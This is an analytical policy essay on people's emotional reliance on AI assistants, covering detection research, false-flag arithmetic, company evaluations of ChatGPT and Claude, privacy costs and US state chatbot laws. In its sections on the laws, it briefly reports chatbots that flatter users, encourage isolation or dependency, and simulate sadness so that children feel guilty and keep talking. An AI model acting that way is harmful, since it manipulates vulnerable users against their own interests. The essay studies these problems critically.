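| Long or late sessions | Times of use over days or weeks | Night shifts, insomnia or exams |
| Returning compulsively | The full record of visits | A job that requires the chatbot |

In a study covered by The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru*, Anthropic found emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 Claude interactions and reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500. The Decoder reports that one user told Claude "you're my oxygen" and that some described technical glitches as losing a partner. Others consulted Claude compulsively about medical or legal matters, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, though each question could have looked ordinary on its own.

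Nguyen and colleagues tested how well language models detect the 14 behaviours in their taxonomy of over-reliance, using the donated Character.AI and Replika conversations. They gave three openly available models one message at a time, with up to five messages before and after it. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the behaviours. Claims that only the AI would suffice were among the easiest to detect, although they appeared in just five transcripts.

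Every set-up missed every example of the other two behaviours, returning compulsively and not needing to talk to other people. Both are close to the core of emotional reliance. The set-ups missed compulsive return because a system that reads 11 messages can't detect that someone has come back six times that day. The other failure is more surprising, because people can say in one sentence that they don't need anyone else. However, the researchers had only five examples of that behaviour and one of compulsive return. One of the paper's authors serves on OpenAI's expert council on well-being.

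Time spent using an assistant is easier to measure but is a weaker sign of reliance. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, longer use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how people's socialising changed, and OpenAI describes the link between extended daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation. A session timer would interrupt an accountant finishing a tax return but miss someone who opens ChatGPT for ten minutes of reassurance 12 times a day.

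A company can recognise a pattern across conversations only if it keeps some record of them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the company's tests, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm where the risk became clear only across several conversations. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

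OpenAI uses these summaries for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not for emotional reliance, though detecting reliance depends even more on history. It mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. Adding reliance would carry risks. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note that someone has no friends could affect later conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring could become surveillance, particularly if a company keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. A company could also use records of which users are lonely to find customers who are unlikely to cancel.

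### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant, the share OpenAI estimated had a heightened attachment. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of the users it flagged would be emotionally reliant.

Odds show why. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is reliant are about 1 to 666. A flag multiplies those odds by the detector's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

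odds after a flag = (1 / 666) × (90% / 1%) ≈ 1 / 7.4

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of reliance by 90, but reliance is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with.

The same arithmetic shows why good test results may not hold in everyday use. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets with one real example for every four messages without the behaviour. At that ratio, about 96% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be right, but only because real cases are more common. The researchers caution that their scores don't show how many flags would be right in ordinary use.

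If a company raises the threshold, it will wrongly flag fewer people but miss more who are reliant. If a stricter setting wrongly flagged only 0.05% of other users and caught half of those who are reliant, about 60% of its flags would be correct. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would still wrongly flag about 600,000 people and miss 900,000 of the 1.8 million who were reliant.

Waiting for a second flag could work better. If the original detector flagged someone twice and its errors were independent, the chance that the person was reliant would rise from 12% to about 92%. In practice the errors would often repeat, as a novelist writing a lonely character could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly.

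In the donated conversations, how often a system would intervene also depends heavily on its threshold. A system that acted on a single message with one of the 14 behaviours would have intervened in 63% of them. One that required the behaviours in at least half of the user's messages would have intervened in about 10%, although a user who sends only two messages would meet that threshold with one.

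Since most flags from a weak signal would be mistaken, the response has to be acceptable even when the person is not reliant. If ChatGPT mentions friends to someone who has plenty of them, that person reads one slightly odd sentence. If OpenAI locked accounts or contacted relatives on the same evidence, about seven out of eight of the people affected would not be reliant. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes intervention.

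They also suggest matching the response to the behaviour. When someone repeatedly defers to the chatbot's judgement, it could ask what they think before giving its own view. When someone begins to treat the chatbot as their only support, it could encourage them to consider other people. When someone is repeatedly distressed about the relationship, it could prepare them for changes by reminding them that its memory or personality may change. The researchers did not test these proposals, and the last one could easily frighten the person.

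### OpenAI's changes in October 2025

OpenAI responds to reliance mainly by training ChatGPT to answer differently. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI on "Respect real-world ties", a new part of the Model Spec under which the model should avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It is a root-level rule, so developers and users can't override it.

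OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, checked them with outside experts, and trained the model on them. More than 170 clinicians contributed over several months, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them and says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier than talking to people.

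That question could help the user understand why they avoid people, but it also invites them to keep talking to ChatGPT. Under the *INTIMA* benchmark, it would count as a follow-up question that prolongs the conversation. With training of this kind, the signal and the threshold are inside the model, so OpenAI can measure how the model replies but cannot simply look up when it starts treating someone as reliant.

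OpenAI evaluated the new replies in three ways:

| Conversations | Judged by | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of its rules |
| Difficult cases, 507 replies | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult cases | Automated graders | GPT-5 from August 2025 | Compliance rose from 50% to 97% |

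OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the automated scores more precisely, as 50.7% and 97.6%. The lower score shows that the August model still had much room for improvement, even though OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had listed avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance among the areas where GPT-5 had improved. Because the test cases were deliberately hard, the score does not mean that the model failed half of all users who relied on it.

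The clinicians found the smallest improvement, but their result is more credible. They found a 42% reduction in failures compared with GPT-4o, while the automated graders' figures imply a reduction of about 95% compared with the August version of GPT-5. If the August version was already better than GPT-4o, the October version should have shown a larger improvement over GPT-4o than over the August version. The two tests used different sets of replies, which may explain some of the gap. The automated graders may also have been easier to satisfy, particularly if they applied the same written guides that OpenAI used in training.

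The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across mental health, reliance and suicide. Since they disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies, a score of 97% mostly shows that the model has learned one standard of good behaviour, not that the standard is right.

OpenAI also added safeguards outside ChatGPT's replies. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that parents would get controls over their children's accounts. By late October, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations to safer models and showing gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. Changing the model is more intrusive than showing a reminder, which is easy to ignore, and this is especially true for someone who chose a model for its conversational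 style.

### Results from 2026

OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance before releasing a model. Its newer tests use simulated users who react to the model's replies and keep pressing it over a long conversation. OpenAI had listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening.

In these simulations, 98.9% of replies by the June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, complied with the rules on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the models replacing GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse in August, with 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.5% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol's failure rate was therefore 3.9%, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.5 Instant. At Sol's rate, a 25-reply conversation would contain about one failure, although these simulated users are far more persistent than most real ones.

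OpenAI described the reliance results as largely comparable and reported a statistically significant decline only for self-harm. It also saw no increase in undesirable replies about reliance when it tried the models with real users. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and does not say who or what graded the replies. Scores have also both risen and fallen between versions, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. The first version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.5%, two updates raised that score, and the August models lost the entire gain.

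OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the next generation of models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added later that month, showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors in the simulated conversations.

The company applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. The model must not engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage those who need support to talk to parents, teachers or other trusted people. Teenagers also get reminders to take a break. With adults, the model should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependency. In separate tests of replies to teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance and Luna 92.7%, compared with 93.7% for the model they replaced, but the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra did better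 than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Predicting a user's age is also a form of detection, and it produces its own errors. A 30-year-old misclassified as a teenager gets a more restricted assistant, while a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult loses the extra protection.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's published safeguards focus on problems related to emotional reliance, rather than on reliance itself. *Protecting well-being of users* covers suicide and self-harm, and sycophancy. The company aims to make Claude empathetic and honest about its limits as an AI through its system prompt and reinforcement learning. In longer test conversations about self-harm, two newer models responded appropriately 86% and 78% of the time, compared with 56% for an older one.

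Anthropic's mental health tests of Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 covered suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports user wellbeing results similar to those of Opus 4.8. These tests matter for people in danger, and less flattery may indirectly reduce reliance. But a model could pass all of them and still encourage someone to spend every evening talking to it. Anthropic's study of attachment and dependency shows that the company can find these patterns in Claude conversations, so it could also test how Claude responds to them.

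Google cited AI disclosures and hotline referrals in the Gavalas case, and Microsoft says it does not pursue engagement with Copilot. Neither statement shows how Gemini or Copilot replies when a user says the assistant is the only one they can talk to.

### Do reminders, redirection and boundaries help?

OpenAI's evaluations measure whether ChatGPT gives the reply the company wants, but not whether the user then calls a friend, ignores the suggestion or moves to another chatbot. There seem to be no published randomised trials of break reminders, redirection or firmer boundaries among people who already rely on a general-purpose assistant.

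The closest experimental evidence is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. People who used colder models became less attached than those who used relationship-seeking ones, but their emotional and social health was no better. This suggests that a reserved manner can limit attachment, at least when the chatbot is reserved from the start. The trial doesn't show what happens when a chatbot that someone has depended on for a year suddenly becomes reserved. Users' reaction to Replika's removal of erotic role-play suggests that this can feel like rejection.

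Redirecting users to other help can go wrong. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a woman confided in a chatbot about her family, and it encouraged her to see a therapist, whom she could talk to without burdening anyone. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The suggestion was sensible, and a safety guide might recommend something similar, but it reminded her of help she couldn't get. A participant in Microsoft's study similarly complained that Gemini kept referring them to a suicide hotline they didn't want.

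The same woman also followed the chatbot's advice to talk to other people about her problems, and said this had helped. Redirection seems to have worked better for her when it led to someone she could reach. An assistant could ask who is available before recommending anyone, although some people will have no one.

Other users reacted badly when a chatbot became distant or critical. A man who had just told Replika about his wife's affair was furious when it asked for his name, and demanded that it pretend to be human for once. A woman whose companion had stopped sending her poems and flowers wondered whether it still cared about the relationship. Another user felt blamed when her chatbot kept tracing her romantic problems to her own emotional patterns. Only the last chatbot was being firm, and none was necessarily applying a safeguard, but a user may not be able to tell a deliberate boundary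 from indifference.

These cases can't show how often redirection or boundaries do harm. All involved companion chatbots, and the researchers chose them from the 12 transcripts in which they had already found signs of harm. Someone who took a chatbot's advice to call her sister and then closed the app would probably not be in those transcripts.

Companies could find out more at little cost. OpenAI already compares new models with old ones by giving them to real users and counting undesirable replies. With users' consent, it could randomly vary how often ChatGPT suggests a break or mentions other people, then ask participants a few months later who they had talked to and whether they had felt rejected.

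## Whether safeguards should follow use or product category

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to signs of reliance by choice, and it could stop. A law could make such protections compulsory, but lawmakers would have to decide whether to require them only of products sold as companions or of any chatbot that a person comes to rely on. The case for following use has four premises:

1. The harm from emotional reliance depends more on how a person and a chatbot interact than on what the company calls the product.
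2. Many harmful patterns of interaction arise in general-purpose assistants.
3. Companies can recognise these patterns well enough to act on them.
4. Acting on them does more good than harm.

If all four are true, rules limited to companion apps will leave out many people they could have helped. Companion apps may still need rules of their own.

### Testing the premises

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, changing a single model's manner changed how attached people became, which is the best evidence that interaction matters more than the product's label. But the model's manner had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so this is evidence about attachment, not harm. None of the main trials tested the question directly by randomly assigning people to either a companion app or an assistant. The label can also shape the interaction, because someone who downloads an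 app advertised as a girlfriend expects affection.

It is easier to show that these patterns arise in assistants. At ChatGPT's current size, OpenAI's 2025 estimate would mean that about 1.8 million users a week show heightened attachment. Replika would match that number if 6% of the 30 million users it had reached by August 2024 were similarly attached, which is quite possible for an app that people download for company. Companion apps may therefore account for most attachment, but the premise holds as long as assistants account for a lot of it.

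Common Sense Media used the same reasoning in a fact sheet supporting New York's 2026 law. It argued that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than AI companions, and that both can produce the same harms. It also argued that teenagers who move from schoolwork to personal topics are more likely to treat a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. The fact sheet is a campaign document, and its claim about schoolwork goes beyond the trial evidence, but some adult ChatGPT users described a similar progression in interviews.

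Whether companies can recognise emotional reliance accurately enough depends on how they respond to it. Most of the users they flag would not be reliant, which is tolerable only if the response is mild.

A company might not need to know which users are reliant. If it knew how often its detector made mistakes, it could estimate the share of reliant users and change the assistant for everyone when that share was too high:

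estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 0.15% of users are reliant, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1.134% of users, and a company that knows both error rates can calculate the correct share of 0.15%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.9%, the detector will flag only 1.034%. A company that still assumes 1% will estimate that 0.04% of users are reliant, about a quarter of the true share. To avoid such errors, it would need people to check a very large random sample of private conversations.

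The premise that safeguards do more good than harm has the least support, given the lack of trials among people who already rely on an assistant, but rules for companion apps have the same weakness. A reminder every three hours that Replika is not human may not help its users either. This lack of evidence is a good reason to start with mild measures that a company can easily reverse, whichever products the law covers.

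### The privacy cost of watching conversations

A woman who tells Claude she hasn't spoken to anyone for a week has given Anthropic information an advertiser would value. She might not have said it if she had known that software was checking her messages for signs of dependence.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law written for three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay. It would bar companies from selling chat logs, using them to target advertising, or profiling users' personalities beyond what a user has expressly requested. A government body would need a wiretap warrant to obtain the logs.

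The bill's definition of profiling excludes the processing of chat logs "for purposes of user safety", so these advocates accept some monitoring. But another clause seems to restrict how a company could use the results. The company could shape the chatbot's replies using only the personal data that the user had typed or uploaded, unless she had asked for something that required other data and had consented. Personal data includes inferences, so a stored note that a user seems isolated might be unusable, although the company could search her old messages again each time.

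The best reply to the privacy objection is to check only the current conversation and store nothing. An assistant can respond to "you're the only one I can talk to" without keeping a file about the user. But it will miss someone who returns 12 times a day. Software on the user's own phone could count those visits without reading any messages, much as phones already report screen time, but the count wouldn't show whether the user came for comfort or for help with bookkeeping.

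Laws that protect only children also reduce users' privacy, because companies have to find out which users are children. In *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, McKinney (2026) describes a set of federal online safety and chatbot bills as censorious and invasive of privacy. In *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, Popular AI (2026) points out that New York's age checks extend the law's effects well beyond children.

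The law requires companies to delete the information immediately after the age check, with narrow legal exceptions, and to offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. An age check with those limits is probably less intrusive than monitoring for reliance, which continues for as long as someone uses the assistant.

### Vague duties

Reliance has no agreed threshold, so a law about it is likely to use vague terms. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, told New York legislators that companies could not determine in advance whether their products complied with the original bill. It asked how anyone could objectively judge when a chatbot "simulate[s] companionship". It also said that a ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate" might cover ordinary public health advice. That phrase remains in the New York State Senate's final text, which,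 read literally, could bar a chatbot from telling a teenager with flu to stay at home. A court would probably read the phrase in context, since it appears beside bans on encouraging secrecy and discouraging professional help.

Legislators addressed some objections but made other problems worse. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticised an earlier version that would have stopped chatbots from using words such as "I" and "me" and let individuals sue. Neither provision is in the law. But the version that CCIA criticised restricted flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The final version drops that condition, so a compliment can be unlawful even if it endangers nobody.

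A broad legal standard can be safer if it applies to a company's overall efforts rather than to each chatbot reply. California's "reasonable measures" standard works this way, and Colorado's attorney general has proposed judging companies partly by how they test, monitor and correct their chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues. This approach gives companies a goal, but they could produce impressive records without helping anyone.

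New York's wording makes mistakes riskier because it covers design features that produce a restricted output "at any point" in an interaction. If an assistant flattered a user in one of every 100,000 replies and sent a million replies a day to New Yorkers who had not passed an age check, there would be ten incidents a day. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalties would total $250,000 a day. The company could argue that one stray sentence is not a "design feature", but the law doesn't settle this.

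### Two hard cases

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum of how New York's restrictions could affect helpful replies. In one, a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." In the other, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts.

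A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you" could be offering encouragement or prohibited flattery. It might also break the restriction on suggesting that it has human emotions, since pride is one. A company could train the chatbot to reply, "It's good that you told someone. Is there an adult you trust who could help?" This would still express approval of what the child did while directing the child to a person.

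The plainer reply may lose little. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not significantly change people's judgement when the advice stayed the same. But those experiments were about quarrels, and a child who has just disclosed abuse might stop talking if the answer sounds cold. The plainer reply also contains praise, so a nervous company might remove praise altogether. California's law would probably allow either reply, because neither contains excessive praise.

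In the allergy case, New York's limit on using health information from earlier sessions makes no exception for warnings. The chatbot could still tell everyone who asks about the candy bar that it contains peanuts, or ask whether the child has any allergies. These approaches work less well when the danger is less obvious, such as a cold remedy that interacts with a medicine the child mentioned last week.

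A parent might be able to fill the gap. The restriction covers only information "acquired from the user", so it arguably would not apply to an allergy that a parent entered in the account settings. In California, a parent could instead turn the chatbot's memory back on.

These examples show drafting problems, but they don't support limiting the law to companion apps. A child with a peanut allergy who talks to Replika needs the same warning as one who talks to ChatGPT. Legislators could fix both problems by restricting only disproportionate praise and allowing a chatbot to remember facts that protect the user's health.

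The sponsors have defended the law in more general terms. New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* quotes Gonzalez saying that companion chatbots "are endangering our youth" and that delay would leave more children open to exploitation. When a committee approved the bill as part of a larger package, she said that "people deserve real care from real people", according to New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness when a child leaves, so that the child feels guilty and keeps talking.

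That is evidence against the claim that simulated emotion is harmless, but it doesn't justify making a chatbot forget an allergy. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, may be able to give a fuller answer, since her office helped write the bill, will enforce it and can issue rules under it. She could explain where encouragement becomes flattery, but she probably could not use a rule to add an exception to the memory limit, because the legislature did not include one.

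### Lost help and adults' choices

Companies may respond to legal risk by withdrawing useful products. The Business Council argued that New York's bill had no exemption for education and would harm students from poorer families who use AI because they can't afford a private tutor. One of its examples was a tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, called the law deeply flawed and said companies might have to restrict homework help and coding assistants.

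An AI tutor can explain fractions without flattering a pupil or claiming to have feelings. The memory rule would restrict it more, because "matters personal to the user" could include a pupil's panic during tests. Companies might also find it cheaper to exclude children than to adapt. These trade groups have a commercial interest in weaker rules, but their warning about tutoring is plausible. The law has not taken effect, so nobody knows whether companies will adapt their tutors or withdraw them.

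Protecting adults raises the question of whether a government should interfere in whom or what they turn to for comfort. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) noted that adults also use and benefit from AI companions. *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that "in many ways, these bills seek to regulate loneliness". A widower who talks to Claude every evening may have no friends to call if Claude suggests it.

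A law can restrict what companies do without restricting what adults do. For minors, Washington's law bars chatbots from soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Adults would lose nothing worthwhile if the same rule protected them, and they could still talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described a flattering model as objective. This strengthens the case for restricting flattery of adults, because these people had not knowingly chosen to be flattered.

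Adults should be able to turn off break reminders and suggestions to see other people, at least when there is no sign of danger. Some emotionally reliant users will do so, but a safeguard that adults can't refuse needs much better evidence than researchers have produced.

### Do companion apps deserve stricter rules?

A company that sells emotional attachment has different incentives from one whose product people would buy without feeling attached to it. If an app acts disappointed when the user leaves, its makers could easily have foreseen that the user would feel guilty. Restricting that behaviour would also disadvantage users less than restricting an assistant's memory, which may store their work as well as what they have confided.

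Supporters of use-based safeguards can reply that ChatGPT, like a companion app, should not be allowed to make people feel guilty for leaving. That is a good reason to hold both to the same minimum standard, but it doesn't rule out stricter duties for a business built on attachment. If two companies' products create equally strong attachment, but only one company advertises and charges for it, the law can reasonably expect more testing from that company.

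A product's category is also useful evidence about its users. If 30% of a companion app's users were reliant, about 97% of the same hypothetical detector's flags would be correct, compared with 12% in an assistant where only 0.15% of users are reliant. The 30% is invented, but flags would be correct more often in any product where reliance is common. The same flag could therefore justify a firmer response in a companion app, provided the response helps.

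Safeguards can, to some extent, follow both product category and use. A company or regulator can use the category to predict what to expect before the first conversation, and the conversation can then show whether a particular person fits that prediction.

### Four designs for a law

Legislators can regulate companion products as a category, set a baseline for all chatbots, restrict particular features, or impose duties based on observed use or the number of users. A single law can combine these approaches.

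| Design | Catches | Misses | Main cost | Examples and supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rules | Products sold for attachment, from the first conversation | People who come to rely on an assistant | Disputes over definitions and exclusions | New York's 2025 law, which the Business Council wanted to test before adding another |
| Baseline for all chatbots | All users, including adults | Reliance that continues despite notices and crisis referrals | Compliance work for harmless bots | Winters and colleagues; states with broad definitions |
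| Limits on features | Flattery, guilt or simulated love, even in an assistant | Reliance on a chatbot that is simply patient and always available | Some useful praise and memory | New York's 2026 law; Common Sense Media |
| Duties triggered by use or user numbers | Repeated signs of trouble, or effects across a very large service | Quiet reliance, and small apps with intense users | Monitoring and false alarms, or arbitrary size limits | Crisis rules in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon; the responses proposed by Nguyen and colleagues |

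Category rules can be the cheapest if the boundary is clear, but it often isn't. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* (VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, 2025) describes a hypothetical hotel that gives its booking assistant a chatty personality to attract business. Narrowing the definition to exclude the hotel's assistant may also exclude ChatGPT. Companies can also lobby over where the boundary is drawn, as NPR found.

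A common baseline of safeguards leaves less room for dispute over which products are covered. The model bill by Winters and colleagues applies to any automated system that simulates conversation, and it protects users of every age. Companies would have to tell people that they are using a chatbot before it produces anything, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person. They would also have to assess the risks to users and publish safety information every month.

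The bill's liability rule is much stricter. A company would be liable for any injury it caused through its chatbot, even if it had taken all reasonable care. That could encourage companies to look for dangers no regulator had listed, but it could also lead them to refuse all emotional conversations, including those that help people in distress. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that requiring companies to display notices and report on what users say about suicide may raise free speech questions under the First Amendment.

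Limits on features directly change how an assistant behaves, and a company can apply them without deciding who is reliant. The case for them is strongest when a feature has little legitimate use, such as a chatbot pleading with a child not to leave. Limits on memory and praise are harder to justify because those features also help people. Even perfectly enforced limits would miss someone who depends on ChatGPT because it answers at three in the morning.

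Among American laws, the crisis rules in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon come closest to a duty triggered by observed use. Tobey and colleagues report that companies there must have a procedure for escalating their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Extending this duty to emotional reliance would be difficult, because dependence is usually less explicit than a statement about suicide. A time limit avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on what people say. The Future of Privacy Forum found no bill early in 2026 that required session limits, but California has since set default limits for children. Applying the same limits to adults would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

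A duty triggered by the number of users would not require monitoring individuals. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for assistants could require large companies to estimate how many people rely on them, publish the method and let independent researchers test it. It would also save small companies some money. The American Innovators Network complained that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California State Assembly's record.

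However, a service's size is a poor measure of its danger to any one person. A companion app with 50,000 devoted users could cause serious harm and never reach the threshold. A sensible law would therefore set a modest baseline for every chatbot, restrict a short list of manipulative features, and require more testing both from companies whose products are built around emotional attachment and from those with very many users. For adults, it would keep responses to individual reliance mild and optional until trials show that something stronger helps. Industry groups would still object to the cost, and some advocates would consider the law too weak. In California, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy supported SB 1119 only on the condition that legislators amend it to make it stronger.
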